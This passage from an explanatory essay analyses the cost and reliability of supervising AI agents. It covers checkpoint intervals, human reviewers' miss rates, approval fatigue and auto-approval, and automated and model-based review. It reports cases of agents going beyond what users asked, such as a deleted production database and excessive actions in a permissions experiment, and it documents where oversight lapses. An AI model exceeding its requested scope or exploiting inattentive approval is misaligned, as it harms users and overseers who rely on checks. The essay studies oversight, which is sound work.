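So far, a check has taken 15 minutes whether it covers three hours of work or fifteen hours. This is plausible if the engineer only needs to compare totals, but not if she has to read the code. Suppose that, on top of the fixed 15 minutes, review takes a fifth as long as the work would have taken a person. That adds $30 for every hour of work reviewed.

| Half-life | Fixed 15-minute checks | With proportional review | Best interval with proportional review |
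|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $1,825 | $3,502 | 2.0 h |
| 20 hours | $1,170 | $2,615 | 4.4 h |
| 80 hours | $916 | $2,239 | 9.1 h |
| No errors at all | $704 | $1,904 | – |

As the agent becomes more reliable, it redoes less work, and the fixed cost of each check is spread over a longer stretch. But as long as the engineer reads everything, her reading cost stays proportional to the amount of work. Each hour of work costs at least $17.60 for the agent and $30 for her time, so the cost of supervised work approaches 2.7 times that of unchecked work. Cheaper computing raises this ratio because it lowers only the agent's cost.

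Supervision is still far cheaper than having the engineer do the job, and it remains cheaper at any half-life above about 1.2 hours. But as agents improve, the more relevant comparison is with not checking at all. With an 80-hour half-life, one unchecked attempt at the billing job costs $704 and fails 29% of the time. Checking throughout costs $1,535 more, which pays only if a failure would cost the shop more than about $5,200. In the earlier example, answering customers' complaints cost $7,500, so checking would pay there. On a job where failures do less harm, the shop should accept the occasional failure or review only part of the work.

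### Whether restarting the agent makes errors more likely

If an agent makes most of its fatal errors early in a run, restarting it from the beginning of a stretch makes it repeat its most error-prone phase. Splitting a job among fresh agents would be even worse, because each of them would have to get through that phase.

Splitting up a job without checks can make it less likely to succeed. Take the earlier Weibull curve, with a shape of 0.7 and a 50% horizon of 5 hours. An agent that does the whole 40-hour job in one run succeeds 5% of the time. If 13 fresh agents each do about three hours of it and nobody checks their work, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.2%.

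Checks change the result because a failure in one stretch no longer ruins the others. Even if every stretch begins with the full opening hazard, the job costs $1,943 with a check every 3.5 hours, only 6% more than under a constant hazard. With a single check at the end, it would cost about $14,500. Assuming the full opening hazard for every stretch is also too pessimistic, because an agent that passes a check can continue with its memory of the job intact, and only failed stretches need a restart.

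Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024) note in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* that when the hazard falls over time, the intervals between checkpoints should get longer. So the engineer would check the agent's plan and first few changes, then wait longer between checks once those had turned out well.

It is also unclear whether the hazard falls within a run. Hamilton (2026), whose analysis is the main evidence that it does, acknowledges that task length and difficulty are nearly impossible to separate in METR's data. If the apparent fall comes only from mixing easy and hard jobs, as discussed earlier, a restart has no special penalty.

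Early checks would still be useful because they help the engineer tell awkward jobs from routine ones. In the earlier mix, where awkward jobs have a half-life of 1 hour, a failed check after three hours raises the probability that the job is awkward from 50% to 88%. The engineer should then check about once an hour, at a cost of $110 per hour of work. Checking an awkward job every three hours would cost $241 per hour of work, well above her own rate of $150.

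### Checks before a risky action

The interval formula assumes that the agent can undo a mistake by going back to the last good state. It gives no protection against an action like the deletion of PocketOS's database. For actions that are hard to undo, the check has to come first, and the rule is simpler. A check is worthwhile when

probability of an error × damage it would do > cost of the check

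If the reviewer would miss some errors, the left-hand side shrinks in proportion. Suppose a wrong deletion would cost the shop $100,000. A $37.50 check then pays for itself if the agent makes this mistake more than once in about 2,700 deletions. The check would never pay for itself on a mistake that costs $20 to fix, even if the agent were always wrong.

The shop can't check everything the agent does this way. At 80 steps an hour, the billing job takes 3,200 steps. If the engineer spent one minute approving each step, her time would cost $8,000, more than if she did the whole job herself. The rule therefore covers only the few actions that could do serious damage, such as deleting live records, charging cards or emailing all the customers.

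It also reverses the earlier decision about the check between testing and switching over. That check costs $19 more than it saves in repeated work. But the 20-hour half-life implies a 19% chance that the agent has made a fatal error during the six hours of testing, and the next step exposes 10,000 customers to the system. If a billing error costs $7,500 in complaints, the check pays for itself even if only one in fifty of those errors would have reached the customers' bills.

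Better backups reduce the need for these checks by limiting the damage from mistakes. If a tested backup cuts the cost of a wrong deletion from $100,000 to $1,000, the $37.50 check is worthwhile only if the agent gets more than about one deletion in 27 wrong. The shop can therefore pay its hosting provider once for some of this protection instead of paying the engineer for every check. Backups don't reduce the need to check emails, because they can't undo sending one.

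The difficult part is estimating the probability of error. A shop won't see enough wrong deletions to measure a rate of one in 2,700, and an agent's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular action. When the damage would be very large, though, a rough estimate is enough, because the check would pay for itself at almost any plausible error rate.

### Where a firm would put its checks

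A firm also has to decide which parts of a job to give to an agent in the first place, and that depends on where the checks are. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person checks the result. AI can also do several steps in a row with a check only at the end, which the economists call a *chain*. If anything in the chain is wrong, the AI starts the chain again. The expected cost is

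cost of a chain = time to check its last step / product of the success rates of all its steps

This is close to the formula for checkpoints, except that computing is free and only the person's time counts. Setting *a* to zero in the interval formula makes computing free, and the best interval becomes 1/*h*, the average time between fatal errors. For an agent with a 5-hour half-life, the best interval rises from 3.0 hours to 7.2, and the agent succeeds on only 37% of its attempts at each stretch. Under a constant hazard, the interval should never be longer than 1/*h*, however cheap computing gets.

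Because a chain needs only one check, giving the AI a step that a person does better can save time overall. In the paper's example, the middle one of three steps takes a person 6 units of time, and the AI gets it right only 30% of the time. On its own, that step should go to the person. But the step before it takes 25 units to do by hand and just as long to check, while the AI gets it right 95% of the time. If the AI does all three steps and a person checks only the last, the work takes 15.6 units. It would take 35.4 if each step were assigned separately to whoever needs less time for it.

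Much of that saving comes from never directly checking the first step, which would take 25 units. In the model, a 4-unit check of the last step reveals any error in the earlier ones. That assumption is reasonable if an early error leads to an obviously wrong result, but it fails for the agent that mistakes cents for dollars and then writes tests containing the same error. For work with many silent errors, the firm would need more checks than the model implies, or more thorough ones.

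Demirer and colleagues also assume that a long chain takes no more time to check than a short one. They note that their argument would still hold if each extra step added a review cost, as long as that cost was less than the step would cost on its own. The $30 of proportional review easily meets this condition, since an hour of the engineer's work costs $150.

In this theory, checks disappear in jumps because a firm can only add or remove whole checks, whereas under the square-root rule the interval between checks grows smoothly as agents improve. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until the AI's quality reaches a certain level. Then the AI does the easy step and a person checks it. Much later, the firm gives the AI the hard step too, without a separate check, although the AI still fails at it more than half the time. A firm might therefore see little benefit from several better models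 in a row, and then reorganise the work when the next one arrives.

The order of the steps also matters. Another example has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If they alternate, each AI step would need its own check, so the firm does everything by hand. The firm gives the two suitable steps to the AI when they are adjacent, because one check then covers both.

The evidence fits this part of the theory. Using data on occupations, business processes and the use of Anthropic's models, Demirer and colleagues find that AI carries out runs of neighbouring steps more often than would happen by chance. They also compare similar steps in different workflows, and find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps on either side. A language model had to supply the order of the tasks for the occupations, but the results also hold for business processes whose order practitioners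 had documented. These tests don't show whether firms put their checks where they should according to the theory, or whether those checks find the errors.

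## How well human review works in practice

The checkpoint formula assumed that the engineer finds every error the agent has made since her last check. Suppose instead that she has a miss rate *m*, so she accepts that share of the faulty stretches. Let *r* be the chance that a stretch of *s* hours is sound, which is 2^(−s/half-life). She accepts a stretch if it is sound, or if it is faulty and she misses the fault. If a missed error ruins the job and no later check finds it, then for a job of *T* hours

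chance that the finished job is sound = [r / (r + m·(1 − r))]^(T/s)

With a 5-hour half-life and a check every 3 hours, *r* is 66%. If the engineer misses a fifth of the faulty stretches, 91% of the stretches she accepts are sound. The 40-hour job has about 13 stretches, and the chance that all of them are sound is 27%.

| Half-life and interval | No review | Misses 40% | Misses 20% | Misses 5% |
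|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, check every 3 h | 0.4% | 8% | 27% | 71% |
| 20 hours, check every 6.8 h | 25% | 55% | 74% | 93% |
| 80 hours, check every 14.7 h | 71% | 87% | 93% | 98% |

A careless reviewer also makes the job look cheaper, because the agent doesn't redo the faulty work she accepts. With the 5-hour half-life, the job costs $1,825 if she catches every faulty stretch and $1,654 if she misses 20% of them.

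Checking more often barely helps if the miss rate stays the same. A check every hour and a half would cost about $350 more and raise the chance of a sound job from 27% to 30%. Even constant checking could not raise it above 33%. A second reviewer who also misses 20% of errors, but different ones, would be a much better use of the money, raising the chance to 76% for about $670. However, an error like confusing cents with dollars might well fool both reviewers.

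The formula is too pessimistic in one respect. An engineer who overlooks the price column on Monday may notice a $4,900 subscription on Wednesday. The agent would then have to redo more work, but the job could still be saved.

Whether the supervised agent still beats the engineer depends on what a failure costs. With a 5-hour half-life and a 20% miss rate, the agent saves about $4,350 of her $6,000 fee, but 73% of jobs fail. The saving disappears if a failure costs more than about $6,000, and the customer complaints in the earlier example cost $7,500. With a 5% miss rate, the saving disappears only if a failure costs more than about $14,700. These comparisons favor the engineer because she is assumed to make no mistakes.

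### How long a good check takes

A miss rate depends partly on how long the reviewer looks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory, in which the chance of still not having found an error falls exponentially with time:

miss rate = e^(−checking time / κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error. In Lijo's illustration κ is 5 minutes, so a 15-minute check misses 5% of errors and an 8-minute check misses 20%. On the billing job, the quicker checks would save the engineer about two and a half hours in all but cut the chance of a sound result from 71% to 27%. The formula is an assumption, and some errors can't be found just by reading for longer. An engineer who doesn't know that the old prices are in cents could read the new code all afternoon without finding the error.

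Lijo then asks how long a reviewer should spend checking a draft, weighing her time against the damage from missed errors. If an error takes 10 minutes to fix when she catches it and 600 when she doesn't, checking is worthwhile as long as more than 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that threshold, a reviewer who follows the best policy always lets through faulty drafts equal to 0.85% of all drafts. A better agent therefore saves her time but doesn't reduce the share of errors in the finished work until it is good enough to need no checks.

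A reviewer's miss rate therefore depends on how often the agent makes errors. Under this policy, she should miss 2.5% of errors when 34% of the agent's stretches are faulty, as in the billing job, but 42% when only 2% are faulty. A firm that measures her miss rate with today's agent can't assume it will hold for next year's.

Trusting the agent too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. In the same illustration, a reviewer who thinks the agent makes a tenth as many errors as it really does saves about 12 minutes per task on checking, but loses 33 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. The opposite mistake wastes 7 minutes. To be 95% confident that she could justifiably stop checking, she would need to check about 352 drafts in a row and find them all sound. If each draft were a 3-hour stretch of work, that would take more than 1,000 hours of work, so a company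 that replaces its billing system once could never gather enough evidence on its own.

Lijo tested over-trust only in AI reviewers. The closest evidence on people comes from an experiment led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which consultants did a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. Consultants without AI took 38 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26 minutes, and 60% got it right. Lijo calculates that the AI was worth using only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have checked little because a wrong answer in the experiment had no consequences.

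### Reviewing a model's work and redoing it

*GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), measured the cost of review more directly. It collected tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations. Across 220 of these tasks, doing the work took an expert 404 minutes on average and cost $361, while judging a model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86.

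Review therefore took 27% as long as the work. The previous section assumed that review takes 15 minutes plus a fifth of the work's length, which would be 96 minutes for a task of this size, so it slightly underestimated the time needed.

In the simplest procedure, an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's running time, *R* the review time, *H* the expert's time for the task and *w* the share of results that experts prefer to a human's, then

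expected time = M + R + (1 − w)·H

She can also keep asking the model for new attempts, which takes (M + R)/w on average if she never gives up. The table shows how much faster and cheaper each procedure was than an unaided expert.

| Model | Win rate | No review: time | One try: time / cost | Repeated tries: time / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× / 0.90× | 0.46× / 0.53× |
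| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× / 1.06× | 1.06× / 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× / 1.13× | 1.28× / 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× / 1.18× | 1.39× / 1.63× |

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert before counting review, and 12% to 39% faster after counting review and rework. Both procedures save time only if the win rate is above (M + R)/H, where M is the model's time, R is the review time and H is the expert's time working alone. That threshold is about 28% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's win rate was well below that level, so an expert who used it and checked its work would have taken longer than one who did the task alone.

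Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, but review time still limits how much time they can save. In an October 2026 reanalysis, Lijo points out that even if every GPT-5 result were acceptable, the expert would spend 113.5 minutes per task instead of 404, a speedup of 3.6 times. A larger speedup would require faster or less frequent review.

The published ratios probably understate what a practised user could achieve, because experts redo everything that loses to the human version, although many losing results would be good enough to use. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only the results rated that poorly, GPT-5 would make her about 2.2 times as fast (calculated from these figures). Patwardhan and colleagues add that a real user would improve her instructions after a failed attempt and review later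 attempts faster.

The analysis assumes that review is perfect and leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, or a little under 2% of all its results. An $86 review that reliably caught these mistakes would pay for itself on them alone if each would otherwise cost more than about $4,700. A leaked customer database would easily cost more than that, but when the risk is only a badly formatted slide deck, review has to pay for itself in some other way.

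### What happens to review when there is more to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged, using AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that other developers can review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, and by then about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

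| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, people at the company commented on about 1.7 times as many as before, but the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold (calculated from the table).

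The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Developers may also have attached the AI label to safer changes.

This result may weaken the case for checkpoints. If a company can halve the share of changes that get a written comment without reversing more of them, perhaps many of the old comments weren't preventing expensive errors, or the automated reviews were catching the same ones. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices that it is wrong, so the reversal rate is least reliable for silent errors, which are the main reason to have checkpoints. An error that overcharged customers for a year would not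 have shown up in this data until one of them complained.

Public projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The rate was under 30% for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. But people had reviewed only about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can't account for all of the shortfall.

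Another study of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026), found that most pull requests made jointly by people and AI were closed without any explicit review. A closed pull request may have been rejected, so this doesn't show how much unreviewed code is in use. The study also found that contributors who did not own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes made without AI.

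### Approving actions without looking at them

Agents also ask for permission before they act. Claude Code, for example, asks by default before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

Most requests are harmless and a careful user would accept them too, so a 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users' own accounts of what they do are better evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers from August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more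 often than those who didn't, so knowing the danger was evidently not enough to make them careful.

A developer can read every line of code an agent wrote and still miss the most damaging thing it did, because an action such as deleting a database leaves no trace in the finished code. Asking users to approve actions in advance can also fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was hard to judge because it didn't show what would happen. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code is inside. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails.

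Measuring how often reviewers miss errors requires an experiment in which the researcher knows which actions are wrong. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day with an agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let about 40% of those seven through (calculated from Yan's results). At that miss rate, the billing job with a 5-hour half-life would have an 8% chance of being sound. An engineer who knows the billing system should do better than a layperson in a simulation, but how much better is unknown.

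Yan also tested whether people do better with fewer interruptions. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but this group let through about 60% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the requests.

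Fatigue alone doesn't explain that result. Eighteen requests is a light workload, and the group with fewer requests did worse. The two designs differed in several ways, so the rules may not be the cause. But the experiment suggests that many people approve an excessive action because it looks reasonable when the agent proposes it, and that better-rested reviewers would do the same.

### Verification as the scarce input

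*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by Christian Catalini and co-authors, argues that verification becomes the main limit on how much useful work agents can do across the economy. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing and shared knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result rises because errors in longer tasks take longer to show up and experts who can judge the work become scarce and expensive.

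The first half of this argument holds even if experts don't become more expensive. Cheaper computing lowers only the agent's part of the bill. On the billing job, if computing became ten times cheaper, the engineer's reading would rise from 63% to 94% of the cost of an error-free hour. There is also some evidence that AI-written work takes longer to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, an AI-written pull request took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval than another of the same size by the same author in the same month.

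Catalini and co-authors expect that the pressure to automate will lead firms to use unverified work rather than slow down to the speed of their reviewers, while hidden risks build up. The software company partly fits this prediction, since about 40% of its extra pull requests had no human review (calculated from the earlier table). If firms usually respond this way, they could drop checkpoints that are worth their cost.

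This can happen only if firms don't see or don't bear the cost of the errors they let through. A shop that pays for its own billing mistakes has a reason to restore the checks after the first bad quarter. It has much less reason if its customers never notice the mistakes, or if each manager who removes a check has changed jobs before the errors are discovered. The argument is strongest for errors that surface late or harm outsiders. Where errors appear quickly and the firm pays for them, scarce reviewers should earn higher wages and get the most important work.

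### How much freedom users give their agents

Users let agents act without asking more often as they gain experience, perhaps because review takes effort and is often poor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was over 40%.

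Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, during about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Users who no longer approve each action beforehand would have more reason to interrupt. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

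Anthropic looked at nearly a million tool calls made outside Claude Code by agents its customers had built. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude made the classifications and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It can also include cases where a person clicked "approve" without reading. But Anthropic can't see reviews that happen later in a customer's own systems. The figures come from one company's products, and about half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Automatic approval may rise with experience partly because people who dislike handing over control never reach 750 sessions. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some users may have been slow to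 change the setting.

More recent evidence points to heavier use but includes less about supervision. A later Anthropic report, based on about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, found that Claude Code was used for an average of 20 hours a week. In the late-summer survey by Wu and colleagues, most developers said agents had reduced their workload, though many found supervising them mentally demanding. OpenAI's researchers still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours.

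### Unused autonomy or the price of errors

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than users give them. Its best evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily, from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jumps when new models came out. If users had been giving models as much autonomy as the models could handle, each better model should have produced a jump. The fall in interventions among Anthropic's staff is also consistent with an overhang.

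Anthropic also contrasts those 45 minutes with METR's 50% horizon of nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though it acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable. The comparison adds almost nothing, because METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and an agent can do several hours of human work in 45 minutes.

On the other reading, users hold back because they bear consequences that the benchmarks leave out. A sensible shop would not let an agent that can finish a 5-hour task only half the time handle customers' cards unsupervised. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions they could limit, observe or reverse. These controls reduce the harm from each error, even if the agent makes just as many. Wu and colleagues also cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who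 would accept less autonomy from agents on work for which the developers were responsible.

But users don't seem to weigh the consequences of errors very carefully. In the same survey, autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities, which looks more like personal habit than a judgment about each task. Some of the variation could still reflect stakes, since one developer may work for a bank and another on a hobby. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. Some of the growth in automatic approval may therefore come from weariness rather than from greater trust in the agent or a belief that its errors do little harm.

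Each reading seems right about a different kind of check. Users probably waste effort approving harmless actions one by one, and agents could take over many of those decisions at little risk. For whole jobs, success rates in real work are low enough that holding back seems sensible. An experiment could distinguish between the readings by giving users the same agent and the same tasks while varying only what a mistake would cost them. If they supervised no more closely when mistakes were expensive, that would be evidence against the second reading.

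Anthropic's figures suggest that approving only the risky steps might cost little. If 0.8% of the billing job's 3,200 steps were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, the engineer would have 26 to approve. At a minute each, that would cost $65 instead of $8,000, and she would have time to read them.

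## Replacing human checks with automatic ones

Each check in the billing job has cost $37.50 because it takes an engineer's time. Under the interval formula, the shop should check far more often if a program could do the same check for $1, so each error would spoil less work. The table uses the same computing cost of $17.60 an hour, under the assumption that both kinds of check find every error.

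| Half-life | Engineer's check: interval | 40-hour job | $1 check: interval | 40-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 59 min | $4,408 | 16 min | $1,027 |
| 5 hours | 3.0 h | $1,825 | 37 min | $837 |
| 20 hours | 6.8 h | $1,170 | 1 h 15 min | $769 |

An agent with a 1-hour half-life and a $1 automatic check costs less than an agent with a 20-hour half-life and an engineer checking its work. The engineer's checks could therefore stop being worth their cost even if models never improved.

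The benefit of an automatic check depends on the share of errors it catches. If it runs very often and catches a third of them, the finished work is as reliable as that of an unchecked agent with 1.5 times the half-life. If it catches nine in ten, the effective half-life is ten times as long.

### Voting on every step

One cheap check is to ask a model the same question several times and accept the most common answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this at every step of Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes.

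In their system, each call to the model supplies the general strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returns one move and the new position. The system repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer (the worst case), then

chance that the vote is right = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

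At 99% accuracy and a lead of 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million steps. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by p/(1 − p), which is 99 in this example. A task 99 times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger to keep the same chance of success, so *k* grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*. Each call moves the right answer ahead by 2p − 1 votes on average, so a lead of *k* takes about k/(2p − 1) calls. Therefore

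total calls ≈ s · k / (2p − 1)

which grows as s·ln(s), only slightly faster than the number of steps. The next table applies the formulas to a model with 99% accuracy.

| Steps | Success without voting | Lead needed for 90% success | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 3 | 3.1 |
| 1 million | practically zero | 4 | 4.1 |
| 100 million | practically zero | 5 | 5.1 |

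Voting less often eliminates the saving, because a call that makes many moves seldom gets them all right. The cost of voting rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers, and required a lead of 3 votes. The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move. Most votes ended almost at once, but one move took 18 rounds for no apparent reason. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or very long. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (fragments of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

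The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each move is tiny, depends only on the current position and has one right answer, and a program can check whether votes match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many important problems can be split up this finely. In a preliminary experiment, models did the splitting themselves, and the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% success.

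In the billing job, converting 10,000 customer records one at a time is much like the puzzle. But working out whether the old prices are in dollars or cents is a single decision, and copies of a model that read the same misleading column name will probably all make the same mistake.

Voting at every step breaks down on the checkers puzzle described earlier, where a few hard moves cause most of the errors. A vote amplifies whichever answer the model favors. If an answer must lead by 3 votes to win, voting raises the accuracy of a move from 60% to 77%, but lowers it from 40% to 23% and from 10% to about 0.1%. Pushkin and Abbé found that voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces on each side, but only from 0% to 16% with 12. One hard move can matter more than the length of the task. GPT-5.2 never solved the 15-piece puzzle by voting, yet it solved the 16-piece one in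 96% of runs.

The lookahead method LEAD starts with several one-move answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model looks ahead from the current position and the previous one, and the system takes a vote on the results. This raised o4-mini's success with 12 pieces to 56% and GPT-5.2's with 15 pieces to 100%, using roughly four to six times as many tokens as plain voting. But if every answer makes the same mistake, the system accepts it. With 17 pieces, GPT-5.2's answers agreed on wrong moves so often that the researchers had to sample 70 answers per move. A shop could call the engineer whenever the votes disagree, but she would not be called for errors on which they all agreed.

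### Compilers and tests

For some work, a program can detect errors without a vote. A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, rejects code whose parts don't fit together. A test runs the code and compares the result with a known answer. A proof checker confirms that every line of a formal proof follows from the lines before it. All three cost very little to rerun once someone has set them up.

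*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), a post on Bun's website, describes a long job that AI agents completed with the help of automatic checks. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and Sumner, its creator, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In May 2026, copies of Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days under his supervision, with up to 64 working at once. Sumner puts the computing cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He had an interest in a good result, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

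The Rust compiler checked the code first and found about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed. Then the agents worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million comparisons. The tests are in a third language, TypeScript, and had already run against the old version, so they didn't depend on how the agents had understood the code. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

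Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, with instructions to assume the change was wrong. In one case, they noticed that the new code released memory that another part of the program was still using, a fault the compiler had accepted.

Sumner worked mostly on the process. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three of the 1,448 files, and then watched the agents for most of the 11 days. When they overwrote each other's work, he changed their instructions instead of repairing the code. Before he merged the result, he checked that the tests were really running, tried the program by hand, and read much of the old and new code side by side.

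If he worked 12 hours a day, he spent about 130 hours on a job that would have taken people around 6,000 hours. That is about 2%, compared with the 27% of the working time that experts in OpenAI's GDPval study needed to review a model's output. But one case can't show how often such runs succeed, and people seldom write long accounts of rewrites they gave up on.

The finished version passed every test on every platform, and the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests. It still had 19 known faults that the old version did not have. In one, an agent had left a placeholder number in the code that stores file names, which cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. Another fault appeared only in release builds, because Rust, unlike Zig, removes a certain kind of check from those builds, along with any work done inside the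 check.

The team has fixed all 19, and the new version went into use despite them. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, evidence that Anthropic's coding agent now runs on the new Bun.

### Models that review other models

Where no test exists, a second model can review the work. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine review systems on the code changes that had introduced 174 known faults in public Python projects. The best systems found about 33% of the faults and nearly half of the most serious ones. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial product, found only 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by how useful its comments were would badly overestimate how many faults it catches.

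On the billing job with a 5-hour half-life, a reviewer that caught a third of the errors would raise the chance of a sound result from 0.4% to about 2%. The study may understate the reviewers' ability, because these faults had already got past whatever review the projects gave them. But it also left out faults that a reader could not have inferred from the code, which favored the reviewers. Models stronger than GPT-5.2, the best one the researchers named, have since appeared. Pereira and colleagues advise teams to use such reviewers to help people, not to decide alone which changes go in.

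AI reviewers also reject good work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct and faulty solutions to more than 700 short programming tasks. The models had to judge whether each solution met the written requirement, without running the code. They often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the prompt also required them to explain their verdict and propose a fix. Those extra instructions seem to bias the models towards finding fault.

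False alarms become a larger share of all alarms as agents improve. Suppose 2% of the agent's stretches are faulty, and a reviewer catches half of those but also rejects 10% of the sound ones. About nine in ten of its alarms are then false. Having the agent redo whatever the reviewer rejects adds only about a tenth to the computing bill, but having a person investigate each alarm costs much more. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its rewards for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

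Models can also sort the alarms that other software raises. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), an industrial study, the best method distinguished real bugs from false alarms with 93% to 94% accuracy. However, firms expect such a method to keep at least 90% of the real bugs, and it kept fewer. The researchers concluded that it could replace one round of manual review at firms that have several.

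### When the checkers share a mistake

A shop might hope to make up for a weak reviewer by adding more reviewers. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors, and an error gets through only if all of them miss it. The table shows how many errors get through. The correlation is the share of errors on which the reviewers all succeed or all fail together, and they are independent on the rest.

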